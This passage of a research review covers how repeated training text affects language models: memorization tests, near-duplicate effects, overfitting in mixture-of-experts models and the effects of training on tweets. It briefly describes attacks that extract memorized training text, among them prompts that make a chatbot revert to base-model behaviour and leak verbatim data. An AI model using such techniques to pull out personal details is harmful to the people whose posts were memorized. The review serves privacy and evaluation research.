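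The choice of test posts could easily distort the result. Wang and Kanamori tested their models on two sets of held-out text, one of which overlapped heavily with the training data. For the models with 35 million parameters, loss was 0.13 lower on the overlapping set than on the other after one pass, and 0.55 lower after 48. Near-copies among the test posts would therefore make repetition look more useful than it is. The experiment would need one test set that keeps the platform's usual mix of posts and another without near-copies. It would also need a test set of ordinary web pages or encyclopedia articles, because a model could keep getting better at predicting comments without learning anything useful for other text.

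## What do models memorize from repeated posts?

Researchers test whether a model has stored a particular post, such as a comment containing someone's phone number, by trying to get the model to reproduce it. A good validation loss doesn't show this. The test works well for long passages but is inconclusive for short, predictable phrases. For example, a model that finishes "Happy birthday to my best" with "friend" may have stored thousands of birthday comments or none.

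### How researchers test for memorized text

The usual test for memorization splits 100 tokens of training text in half. The researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix, and has it generate 50 more by greedy decoding, which means choosing the most probable next token at every step. If the output exactly matches the second half of the training text, it counts as verbatim extraction.

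A near-verbatim test also accepts small differences, for instance up to five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. Probabilistic extraction replaces greedy decoding with a calculation. Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the chance that a model generates the continuation y₁ … yₙ after a prefix x is

p = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

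Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that the amount of memorization detected depends on the test. They gave an early Meta model, Llama 1 13B, a prefix from *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding produced a slightly different continuation, so the verbatim test failed. But the exact text had a probability of 0.143, so the model would produce it about once in seven attempts. Counting two near-matches as well raised the probability to at least 0.358. In a test of the open model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, 1.42% of sequences were extractable with exact matching and 2.57% with near-matches included.

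Few tweets are long enough for the usual memorization test, which prompts a model with the start of a text and checks whether it reproduces the rest. A researcher could split a typical 30-token tweet into two 15-token halves, but a model is more likely to produce a shorter continuation correctly without having memorized it.

String matching can also miss memorized templates. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found a generated math question that differed from a post-training example mainly in its wrong answer options. Its string similarity to the original was 0.70, below the common cutoff of 0.9, but its embedding similarity was 0.99. They estimate that string matching undercounted such reproductions at least tenfold. However, embeddings could easily overcount memorized comments, since almost any birthday greeting resembles one in the training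 data.

### More copies, larger models and later training

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of training examples from OpenAI's GPT-2, and in 2023 they showed that longer prefixes make exact reproduction more likely. According to the survey by Xiong and colleagues, Carlini's group also found that memorization grows roughly with the logarithm of model size. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues found that memorization grows faster than the number of copies, and that models seldom memorize text with few copies in the training data.

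Most of this research relied on copies that happened to be in the training data. A much-copied sentence may also be a simple one, so it is hard to tell which property caused the memorization. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) solved this by choosing at random which texts to copy. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. For some of the models, they added book passages, biographies, chats and test questions to the training data, each appearing between 1 and 256 times.

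The table shows how often the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens had a lower loss on a planted text than on one the researchers had held back. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Copies | Passages from little-known books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

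Planted texts that appeared only once left almost no trace by this measure, while memorization was unmistakable at 64 copies. The larger model memorized more than the smaller one at the same number of copies. It memorized less when the same planted texts were in a larger corpus, so a post that 16 people have copied is more likely to be memorized from a small training set than from a huge one.

Loss is a more sensitive measure of memorization than verbatim reproduction. In the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss on it, but the model didn't reproduce passages verbatim more often until there were 16 copies.

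Memorization also depended on when the planted texts appeared in training. When they appeared only in the first quarter, the final 1-billion-parameter model hadn't retained them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the copies were spread throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive text early. This wouldn't protect posts if a developer trains on the same corpus for several epochs, because every post would appear again in the last one. The Hubble models trained for only one epoch, so we can't tell from them whether three epochs have the same effect as three copies within one.

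### How much a model can store

In 2025, Morris and colleagues estimated how much models can memorize by training them on random data. Such data has no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction had to come from memorization. They found that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Suppose a 30-token tweet has a loss of 3 nats per token before the model memorizes it. Storing the tweet exactly would take about 130 bits, so the model would have room for about 220 million tweets if it stored nothing else. Pfeffer and colleagues collected a single day of Twitter, which contained nearly 170 million original tweets and replies. A model of this size therefore couldn't memorize most of a platform's posts, but it has plenty of room for the most repeated ones. Stock greetings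 take up very little of that room because a model can predict most of their words without memorizing them.

### Altered copies still count

Lee and colleagues reduced the amount of text their models copied roughly tenfold by removing exact and close duplicates from the training data. Many looser copies survive such methods and also contribute to memorization. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted synthetic 100-token sequences in the training data of four small models, along with altered copies of each. They measured how strongly the model had memorized the original, then calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. Dividing that number by the number of altered copies gives ρ, the effect of one altered copy on memorization relative to that of an exact copy.

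| Change to each copy | ρ |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.70 |
| One random token inserted between all tokens | 0.21 |

Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced increased memorization more than one exact copy did. Shared tokens mattered much more than shared meaning. Replacing words with plausible alternatives led to only slightly more memorization than replacing them with random ones.

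Near-copies are common even in cleaned data. In SlimPajama, a web-based corpus whose developers had already removed duplicate documents, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 with up to 10% of their tokens changed. Shilov and colleagues estimate that each near-copy adds 0.6 to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, so those 3,000 would add as much as 1,800 to 2,400 exact copies. The first version of their study, *Mosaic Memory* (2024), also found that replacing four well-spaced tokens in a 100-token sequence can prevent a program that looks for shared 50-token passages from detecting the copy.

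The two concert posts that MinHash would almost never match differ in one word out of 12. Nobody has tested whether the results for 100 tokens hold for such short posts. If they do, 1,000 variants with a different word changed in each would have the effect of at least 600 exact copies.

The result is less worrying for names inside a template. Shilov and colleagues replaced tokens at random positions, so any given word of the original still appeared in most copies. In a template, only the names change. A thousand comments like "gorgeous @anna @ben" reinforce the word "gorgeous" and the habit of tagging two people, but if every comment tags different friends, no pair of names is repeated.

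A detail is more exposed when it stays the same while the words around it change, like a phone number that a seller adds to many different advertisements. Wei and colleagues trained some models on paraphrases of each biography and others on exact copies. At high numbers of copies, the larger model trained on paraphrases revealed personal details from a name alone more accurately than the one trained on exact copies. This is compatible with Shilov and colleagues' finding about meaning, because they measured memory for a particular wording, whereas a model can learn a person's birthday from many different sentences.

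### Telling a memorized post from a predictable one

A model can reproduce a short text without having memorized it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show this in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, using a method that searches for a prompt to make a model output a chosen sentence. Earlier work had used the method to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky about missed shots. The researchers did the same with Llama 2 13B, but they also got the model to output a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after its training ended. Llama 2 may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this method can't establish that it did.

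Their solution is to compare each training text with similar texts that the model can't have seen. These controls should have the same source, format and length, and the researcher must test them in exactly the same way. The score of a text is usually the probability p that the model generates its continuation. With N controls, the test computes

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

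A small p-value means that hardly any unseen text is as easy for the model to reproduce. The researcher sets an acceptable rate of false claims in advance, such as 1%, and claims memorization only if the p-value is at or below that rate.

The main experiment used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that predate OLMo 2 32B's training cutoff and 5,000 from newer entries. Given a 50-token prefix, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens of 7.54% of the older passages. The newer passages gave an estimated false-positive rate of 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was no more than the model achieves on unseen text. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% for older passages and 0.04% for newer ones. The 0.04% came from a single match with text that turned out to be in the training data.

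Long continuations therefore produce fewer matches but much better evidence of memorization. When the researchers calibrated the probabilistic test to a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, they could attribute 2.64% of the 50-token continuations to memorization, compared with 1.06% of the 10-token continuations. This makes it harder to audit a model for memorized comments, since most comments can only provide short continuations.

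The same test can be worked through for two invented posts, each with 999 controls:

- **A stock comment:** "Happy birthday to my best friend, hope you have an amazing day". Given the first five words, the model produces the rest with a probability of 0.02. Of 999 birthday comments written after the training cutoff, 240 score at least as high. The p-value is 241/1,000, or 0.241, so the test supports no claim of memorization.
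- **A distinctive post:** "Lost a green accordion on the 7:40 ferry, please ring Morag on", followed by an eight-digit number. The model gives the correct number a probability of 0.00001. None of 999 newer lost-property posts with a phone number scores as high, so the p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001. This is strong evidence of memorization.

The model is 2,000 times more likely to reproduce the ending of the birthday comment than that of the accordion post, but only the accordion post passes the test. A model guessing digits at random would produce the number in that post with a probability of about one in 100 million.

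Finding controls for the birthday comment is harder than the example suggests. Cooper and colleagues treat a text as unseen only if the training data contain no near-copy of it, and most new birthday greetings fail this condition because somebody has already posted almost the same words. Keeping these greetings as controls raises the threshold and may hide real memorization, but removing them leaves only unusual greetings, which don't make a fair comparison. A high p-value therefore doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorized the greeting. A low p-value would show only that the model had memorized the wording from some near-copy, not who posted it.

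Testing more posts also produces more false positives, because the false-positive rate applies to each post. At a rate of 0.1%, a test of a million unmemorized posts would wrongly flag about 1,000 as memorized.

Memorized text can also be practically impossible to extract. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1's training data, with a later novel by the same author. This comparison indicated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% was likely enough that 100,000 attempts would almost certainly produce it word for word. They therefore propose calling a text extractably memorized only if it passes the comparison and a realistic number of attempts would reproduce it. The accordion owner's number would take about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of appearing at least once, so it would fail the second condition if attempts were limited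 to 100,000.

### Is repetitive text easier to memorize?

Borkar and colleagues provide the most relevant comparison, though they studied fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset) rather than pretraining. They trained Pythia 1.4B, an open model, for one epoch on a million sequences from each of six sources. The model memorized 4.6% of the sequences from emails and 4.1% of those from chatbot conversations, but only 0.015% of those from general web pages. They excluded sequences that the model could already complete before fine-tuning, which removes much of the problem that a model can complete predictable text without having memorized it.

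On average, memorized sequences were more compressible and easier for the original model to predict, but compressibility alone was a weak guide to memorization. For web pages, it distinguished memorized sequences from others only slightly better than chance. Overlap with the rest of the dataset was a better guide. In one group of chat sequences that were about equally easy for the model to learn, short runs of words from the memorized sequences recurred elsewhere in the data a median of 5,100 times, compared with 105 times for the others.

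This suggests that templated text is easy to memorize mainly because its phrases recur across the corpus. In the study's second family of models, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the share of sequences memorized grew in proportion to N^0.39 to N^0.83, depending on the source, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger would thus memorize 2.5 to 6.8 times as many sequences. Removing the 10% of sequences that a classifier rated most at risk of being memorized lowered memorization of the chats from 4.9% to 2.9%.

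Zhang and colleagues found that about 79% of the samples memorized by Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters had low redundancy, which they define as varied, information-dense text. This need not contradict the claim that models memorize frequently repeated text, because redundancy within a text is different from the number of copies of it. A legal disclaimer can have a varied vocabulary and still appear under millions of emails.

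But their redundancy scores are difficult to interpret. The measure should lie between 0 and 1, yet the averages are between 4.15 and 4.45. Those values would make sense as the plain entropy of a 32-token text, which can't exceed 5 bits. If the scores are entropies, "low redundancy" would mean repetitive text, and the finding would agree with Borkar and colleagues. The 79% is therefore poor evidence either way.

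In their largest model, the score for samples that didn't count as memorized rose from 0.15 to 0.40 as their words became more common, after an initial dip. The score for memorized samples changed little. This fits the distinction between predicting and storing, since common words are easier to predict, but a model that has stored a sentence can reproduce it whether or not its words are common.

### Names, handles and deleted posts

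How easily someone can extract a personal detail depends on what they already know. In the Hubble experiments, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens needed only 16 copies of a biography to fill in missing details with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt included most of the other facts. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only a name. It also varied by type of information, and results for email addresses, occupations and identification numbers differed from those for other details, so a model can memorize one fact from a post without memorizing another.

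Wei and colleagues also planted conversations with randomly assigned usernames. After training on 64 copies of a conversation, the larger model could match a description of a person to the right username, from a choice of ten, 34% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It did little better than chance when choosing the right description for a username. This is limited evidence that training on posts can teach a model to connect a username with its owner's interests, although people rarely post the same conversation that many times.

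Models may be more likely to memorize well-known handles. Xiong and colleagues cite research in which models with larger token vocabularies memorized more, especially names, web addresses and uncommon phrases. Such strings can become single tokens, which a model can reproduce in one step.

Post-training can stop an assistant from revealing personal details in ordinary use, but it doesn't reliably remove them. Xiong and colleagues describe an attack in which Nasr and colleagues used prompts to make a chatbot revert to continuing text like a base model. It then produced up to 150 times as much verbatim training text as it did for ordinary queries. Other researchers used fine-tuning to bring back personal information from pretraining. In a study of code, text that a model had memorized during fine-tuning mostly persisted after reinforcement learning. None of these studies measured how many social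 media posts survive post-training, but their results make it unsafe to assume that a refusal means the information is gone. The risk is higher for a model with downloadable weights, such as Llama 4, because anyone can fine-tune it further.

Deleting a post from a platform doesn't change a model that has already trained on it, and quotes or reposts may remain in the next model's training data. A company can try to remove the post from the model's weights, a process called unlearning. Wei and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on the larger model, trying to make it forget half of the texts it had seen 256 times and keep the other half. No method made the model forget the targeted texts as if it had never seen them while leaving the rest intact, and all three damaged its memory of the texts it was supposed to keep.

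These experiments didn't test deleted posts directly. A post that appeared once would usually leave a much weaker trace than a text with 256 copies. If many people had copied the post, the more dependable remedy is to remove it and its near-copies from the data and train a new model.

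## Do mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated text?

Muennighoff and colleagues used dense models to study repeated text. The second LessWrong commenter suspected that some experts in a mixture-of-experts model (MoE) would overfit sooner, and later work largely supports this. Heavy repetition harms an MoE more than a dense model that uses the same compute per token, but with light repetition the MoE still performs better. The comparison also changes if the dense model has as many total parameters as the MoE.

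### How routing works

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a feed-forward network that processes tokens one at a time. An MoE replaces this network with several parallel ones, the experts, and adds a small component called the router. For each token, the router gives every expert a score, and only the k experts with the highest scores process the token. If h is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the model, the output is

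y = Σ gᵢ(h) × Eᵢ(h),

where the sum runs over the k chosen experts, Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(h) is its weight, which comes from the router's score. Suppose there are four experts with scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2. If the scores serve directly as weights, the output is 0.5 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's, and the other two experts do no work. Training adjusts the router along with the experts, so the model learns where to send each token.

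Compute per token depends mainly on the number of active parameters, so a developer can add experts without increasing it much. A model's sparsity is the ratio of its total parameters to its active parameters.

An MoE could overfit sooner because it has more parameters in which to store details of the training text, and because each expert trains on only some of the tokens. If a layer has 64 experts, uses four per token and spreads the work evenly, each expert processes one sixteenth of the text. If the model trains on 50 million unique tokens 32 times, or 1.6 billion in total, each expert processes 100 million tokens. But if the router sends it the same ones on every pass, only about 3 million of them are unique.

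### Equal compute, but more parameters

Jha and colleagues tested MoEs with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters (the largest had 8.5 billion in total). They compared each MoE with a dense model that had the same number of active parameters, and trained both on about 20 tokens per active parameter. They varied the repetition rate from 1 to 1,024. At a rate of 4, a model trained four times on a quarter of the text.

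The dense models' validation loss rose slightly at 8 repetitions and sharply above 64. For the MoEs, the rise was already noticeable at 4. The MoEs had started with a lower loss, so they stayed ahead of the dense models up to 16 repetitions, but at 32 they fell behind. The table gives the average losses from five runs of the smallest dense model and of an MoE with the same active parameters and three times as many in total:

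| Held-out text | Dense, no repeats | Dense, 32 repetitions | MoE, no repeats | MoE, 32 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (C4) | 4.86 | 5.27 | 4.53 | 6.04 |
| Reddit | 4.74 | 5.12 | 4.46 | 5.95 |
| Academic papers | 4.48 | 4.93 | 4.12 | 5.66 |
| Wikipedia | 4.67 | 5.16 | 4.31 | 5.87 |
| Code | 4.65 | 6.68 | 4.23 | 7.46 |
| Average of 11 test sets | 4.81 | 5.48 | 4.46 | 6.32 |

Loss on Reddit text rose by 1.49 for the MoE and 0.38 for the dense model, which shows that repeating other text can make an MoE much worse at predicting Reddit discussions. This is the study's only result for social media text, and it doesn't show what happens when a model trains on repeated posts, because the training mix had no separate Reddit source.

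The MoE's training loss fell from 4.26 to 3.17 over the same range, while the dense model's fell only from 4.57 to 4.27. The MoE was clearly overfitting. At still higher repetition rates, validation loss peaked and then fell. These small models scored close to chance on most question-answering tests, so we can't learn much from the experiments about how repetition affects an MoE's abilities.

Because more repetition meant less unique text, a higher loss at 4 repetitions means that repeated text was worth less than new text. A developer with no new text could still benefit from training for more than three epochs. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), small MoEs were still improving on held-out text after about 14 epochs over 117 million tokens of Wikipedia. The gap between their training and validation losses was 0.13 to 0.15, compared with 0.02 for a dense model, so they may have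 been fitting details of the training text even as they improved.

Total parameters predicted the damage from repetition better than active parameters did. Repetition was more harmful when Jha and colleagues increased the total, whether by adding experts or by making each expert larger. It also affected a dense model with 194 million parameters about as strongly as MoEs with 158 million and 244 million total parameters, even though those MoEs had only about 82 million active parameters.

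The researchers suspected that the number of unique tokens per total parameter was responsible. Yet when they trained the smallest models on four times as much text, which quadrupled this ratio at each repetition rate, the pattern hardly changed. This does not necessarily contradict Chai and Xiong's finding that longer training relative to model size makes dense models more tolerant of repetition. By their formula, a fourfold increase in tokens per parameter raises the number of epochs at which repeats lose half their value by only about 40%, and an experiment that doubles the repetition rate at each step could easily miss a shift that small.

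### Different texts and mixtures

The MoEs that Jha and colleagues trained fell behind the dense models somewhere between 16 and 32 repetitions, whether the text was web pages, code, academic papers or Wikipedia.

Filtering the text didn't protect the MoEs from repetition either. The researchers combined a raw web crawl with a strictly filtered version of it in five proportions, from all raw to all filtered. A larger share of filtered text lowered the loss, but repetition harmed the MoEs about equally in every mixture. The filter keeps only 2.4% of the crawl, so a developer who uses it may have to repeat the remaining text many times. In these experiments, one pass over raw pages worked better than 32 passes over filtered ones, although the researchers expect something in between to work best.

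These results make it less likely that MoEs are especially vulnerable to low-quality text. They don't settle whether short, near-identical comments are worse for MoEs, because a badly written web page can still differ from every other page in the corpus.

The researchers also combined new web pages with repeated code or academic papers. For example, one 1.6-billion-token run contained 800 million tokens of new web pages and 100 million tokens of code repeated eight times. Adding new web pages reduced the damage from repeating academic papers, especially when the papers made up a small share of training, but it didn't help with repeated code. Loss on web pages rose only when the repeated text made up at least half of the mixture.

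The researchers' explanation is that academic writing resembles web text more than code does. With only two kinds of repeated text, this is only a reasonable guess. Sedova and colleagues found that general text made it safer to repeat several kinds of scarce text, including German and mathematics, so similarity may not be the only factor. If similarity does matter, a large supply of new comments might help when a developer repeats forum discussions, but do little for repeated textbooks or code.

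### What happens inside the model

To find out whether experts keep receiving the same tokens, Jha and colleagues saved copies of each model during training and ran them on a fixed sample of 16,384 tokens. They calculated the share of tokens whose highest-scoring expert was the same as in the previous copy. For an 80-million-parameter MoE with 64 experts, this share was about 2% at step 200, no better than chance. It reached 60% by step 400 and was above 95% by the end of training. Repetition made routing slightly more stable up to a rate of roughly 16 to 32, but stability fell at higher rates.

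Routing also settles early in much longer runs that weren't designed to study repetition. *OLMoE* (2024), on an open model with 64 experts, reports that after 1% of pretraining, up to about 60% of expert choices matched those of the finished model, and after 40%, up to about 80% did. In *FLAME-MoE* (2025), agreement with the final routing passed 70% in most layers by the midpoint of training. An expert may therefore see much the same part of the corpus in every epoch.

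To test whether the experts had learned different things, which stable routing alone wouldn't prove, the researchers disabled one expert at a time in the finished models and measured how much the loss on held-out text increased. The median increase was 1.1 times as large with 32 repetitions as with no repeats in a model with 16 experts, and 2.3 times as large in one with 128. After heavy repetition, the remaining experts were less able to compensate for a missing one, particularly in the sparser models that also overfitted most.

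Dropout made the models less dependent on individual experts and greatly reduced overfitting. Jha and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether it made expert choices slightly more or slightly less stable, but they conclude that it had no real effect on how early those choices settled. They therefore infer that overfitting comes mainly from what the experts learn, not from the router.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, since dependence on single experts could be a side effect of overfitting. Dense models with a similar number of total parameters degraded about as much, even though they have no router. The simplest explanation is therefore that extra parameters make memorization easier, and fixed routing may add to the problem.

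When formulaic comments repeat a stock phrase in similar contexts, the router will probably send it to the same experts each time. This could confine any harm to those experts or make them overfit more. None of these studies traced social media phrases through a router.

### Which remedies work

Jha and colleagues tried seven forms of regularization. Four of them greatly reduced the harm from heavy repetition, and all four work by randomly removing part of the model's output during training:

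- **Dropout** sets individual numbers in the output of each part of a layer to zero.
- **Expert dropout** does the same inside the experts only.
- **Feed-forward output masking** removes the combined output of the experts for some tokens.
- **Expert output masking** removes the output of individual experts that the router has chosen.

With strong enough dropout, MoEs could outperform dense models even at 64 repetitions, but strong dropout raised the loss when there was little or no repetition. Feed-forward output masking raised the loss less in that case and helped about as much at high repetition rates. None of the methods did as well as training on the same total amount of new text.

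Three other methods had no measurable effect: gradient clipping, which limits the size of each weight update; router jitter, which adds random noise to the router's input; and weight decay. Weight decay had helped dense models considerably in the experiments by Kim and Lovelace and their colleagues. The difference may be due to the settings, since Jha and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.4, whereas Kim and colleagues found that the best value was between 0.8 and 3.2. Much stronger weight decay might therefore still help an MoE. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also reports that ordinary language models learn much more from limited data with a suitable combination of dropout and weight decay.

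Earlier evidence for dropout comes from *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (Xue, Fu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained T5 models, which learn to fill in missing words, on about 134 million tokens repeated 256 times. A dropout rate of 0.1 raised a dense model's accuracy on held-out text from 61.7% to 62.9%. With enough new text, the same rate lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 63.6%. Larger models needed more careful tuning, so the researchers tested dropout rates on an MoE, which takes less compute than a dense model of similar total size. The MoE and the dense model both did best with a rate of 0.2 or 0.3.

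### Why the choice of baseline matters

That shortcut worked because dense and MoE models overfitted alike when their total parameters were similar. Xue and colleagues compared a dense model with 784 million parameters and a 16-expert MoE with 701 million. Their curves were almost the same, although the MoE used only 39% as much compute per token. A larger pair, with 2.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, gave a similar result. But the MoE overfitted much more than a dense model that used the same compute per token and so had fewer parameters.

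*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang et al., 2025) compares MoE and dense models with equal total parameters, training compute and unique text. An MoE needs less compute per token, so it can process more tokens with the same total compute. If the supply of text is fixed, it has to repeat text to do so.

Their dense model with about 7 billion parameters trained once on 68 billion tokens. The MoE had the same total size but used only 20% of its parameters for each token, so it could go through the same text 4.65 times. The researchers measured validation loss in bits per character, where lower is better:

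| Model | Training text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 68 billion tokens, once | 0.4736 |
| Dense, with about twice the compute | 130 billion tokens, once | 0.4594 |
| MoE | 68 billion tokens, 4.65 times | 0.4590 |
| MoE | 158 billion tokens, twice | 0.4549 |
| MoE | 316 billion tokens, once | 0.4543 |

The mixture-of-experts (MoE) model beat the dense model even when its training text was repeated, and kept about three quarters of the lead it would have had with new text. Training for two epochs worked almost as well as a single pass over twice as much text. With more than two epochs, the 7-billion-parameter MoEs consistently did worse than they would have on new text.

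Validation loss may understate the harm from repetition. After fine-tuning, the MoE trained on new text scored 32.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, while the one trained on repeated text scored 24.6%, about what guessing would give. The researchers concluded that reuse harms knowledge but has little effect on reasoning. The fine-tuned scores give only mixed support for the claim about reasoning. With repetition, the score on one reasoning test rose from 35.6% to 48.9%, but scores fell on the other two and on both mathematics tests. The loss of knowledge may also be due less to overfitting than to the smaller corpus, which probably contained fewer facts.

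These results are compatible with those of Jha and colleagues. At equal compute per token, an MoE has more total parameters than the dense model, so it has more room to overfit. At equal total size, it has no extra parameters, and the compute it saves can be used for more training. The two studies also agree on light repetition, since Li and colleagues repeated text fewer than five times in this comparison, and Jha and colleagues' MoEs were still ahead at that point.

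However, the baseline doesn't explain every result. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an MoE with 1 billion active and 8 billion total parameters for 96 epochs on 1 billion tokens. It did worse than dense models of either size. The 8-billion-parameter dense model may have benefited from using far more compute per token, but Xue and colleagues found that compute made little difference to overfitting. Ni, Liu and colleagues also caution that a rising validation loss doesn't always mean worse results on other tasks.

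The evidence that MoEs overfit more to repeated text doesn't extend to all sparse models. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, studied models in which some individual weights are zero and training changes which ones. When half the weights were zero, R*, a constant that is higher when repeated text loses value more slowly, rose from 4.4 to 6.9. They argue that this training spreads the updates over more weights, whereas each expert in an MoE still trains like a small dense network.

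### More memory than reasoning

The extra parameters in an MoE are especially useful for storing facts. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained models on invented phone books of different sizes and recorded the largest one for which each model gave at least 90% of the numbers correctly. MoEs matched dense models with the same number of total parameters, even when they used only two of 64 experts per token. An MoE with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many parameters.

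Adding experts helped much less with finding the shortest path through a network, a reasoning task where active parameters better predicted success. A similar split appeared after training on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary or mathematical text. Total parameters determined how well a model answered factual questions, while active parameters mattered more for common sense and mathematics. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) also found that memorization improves with more parameters, while reasoning depends on active compute and a suitable number of tokens per total parameter.

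MoEs also showed signs of overfitting without deliberate repetition. Jelassi and colleagues tested their models on mathematics problems from a dataset the models had trained on for a single pass, and on similar new problems. Above 159 million parameters, the gap between the two scores was larger for MoEs than for dense models of the same total size. So an MoE may depend more on the particular examples it has seen, even when compared with a dense model that has as many total parameters.

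These studies suggest that an MoE would store more repeated posts than a dense model with the same active parameters, but none of them measured this directly. *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes the way MoEs memorize as still poorly understood.

### Llama 4 Scout and Maverick

If overfitting depends on total parameters, then the total is also the right number to compare with the amount of training text. Meta's published figures give about 367 tokens per total parameter for Llama 4 Scout and 55 for Maverick:

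| Model | Tokens processed | Total parameters | Tokens per total parameter | Total / active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest MoE tested by Jha and colleagues | 20 billion | 8.5 billion | 2.4 | 8.5 |
| 7-billion-parameter MoE tested by Li and colleagues | 316 billion | 6.5 billion | 48.5 | 5.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22 trillion | 400 billion | 55 | 23.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 109 billion | 367 | 6.4 |

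These token counts include any repeats, and for Llama 4 they also include images. Both models had far more data per parameter than the small MoEs in which repetition did the most damage. Even if Maverick had trained on all its data four times, it would have had about 14 unique tokens per total parameter, compared with about ten for the MoE that kept its lead after 4.65 epochs. By this measure, a few epochs are unlikely to have caused serious overfitting in either Llama model.

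Maverick is the more doubtful case. It has almost four times as many total parameters as Scout but was trained on just over half as many tokens. It is also sparser than any model Jha and colleagues tested, and about 47 times larger than their largest. Their experiment with four times as much text suggests that a high ratio of tokens to parameters may offer less protection than the table implies.

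These averages also don't rule out memorization of individual Facebook and Instagram posts, and Maverick has ample capacity to memorize posts that were copied many times. At the earlier estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, its 400 billion parameters could hold about 180 gigabytes, compared with about 8 gigabytes for a dense model with 17 billion parameters. That estimate comes from GPT-style models and may not apply to an MoE of this size.

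The hypothetical run in the LessWrong thread would be riskier than either released model. With 750 billion active parameters and one eighth of the model active at a time, it would have about 6 trillion parameters. Its 30 trillion unique tokens would be 40 per active parameter but only 5 per total parameter, half as many as in the 4.65-epoch experiment. The first commenter predicted that three epochs would be nearly as good as three times as much new text. That is less certain for an MoE than for a dense model, though three epochs would probably still be better than one.

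## What happened when models were trained on tweets?

Xing and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how social media text affects a model's behavior. They trained four finished assistants further on tweets, then tested their reasoning, handling of long texts, safety and personality. They call the effect "brain rot", slang for what trivial online content supposedly does to people. They released the study in October 2025 and have since revised it.

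Training on short, popular tweets made the models worse, one of them much worse. But random tweets caused much of this damage too, and ordinary web pages caused some of it. Little evidence suggests that repetition caused the damage.

### How the experiment worked

The four models were Llama 3 8B and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. All had already been through post-training. The researchers then gave them continual pretraining, which is further next-token training on new text. Each model went three times through 1.22 million tokens of tweets, roughly the length of ten novels.

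The researchers defined junk in two ways and built a control set for each:

- **M1 (engagement):** Junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no more than 500 such reactions.
- **M2 (content):** GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, labeled tweets as junk if they contained things like conspiracy theories, clickbait or boasts about exotic vacations. Control tweets were those it judged accurate, thoughtful or educational. Its labels matched human judgments 76% of the time.

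The M1 control set is far from typical, since only 1.3% of the tweets in the source data had more than 100 tokens.

Continual pretraining can make an assistant worse at following instructions, so the researchers instruction-tuned every model afterward on 5,000 example answers from Alpaca, a public dataset. The base model in their comparisons received this tuning but no tweets.

The researchers tested reasoning with ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and asked the models to think step by step before answering. In RULER, the long-text test, the model must find or combine information hidden in 4,096 tokens of text. To test safety, the researchers gave the models the harmful requests in AdvBench and had GPT-4o rate how dangerous each response was. In TRAIT, the personality test, the model reads descriptions of situations and chooses a response to each.

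### More junk, lower scores

To look for a dose-response relationship, the researchers mixed M1 junk and control tweets in different proportions. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Test | No tweets | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
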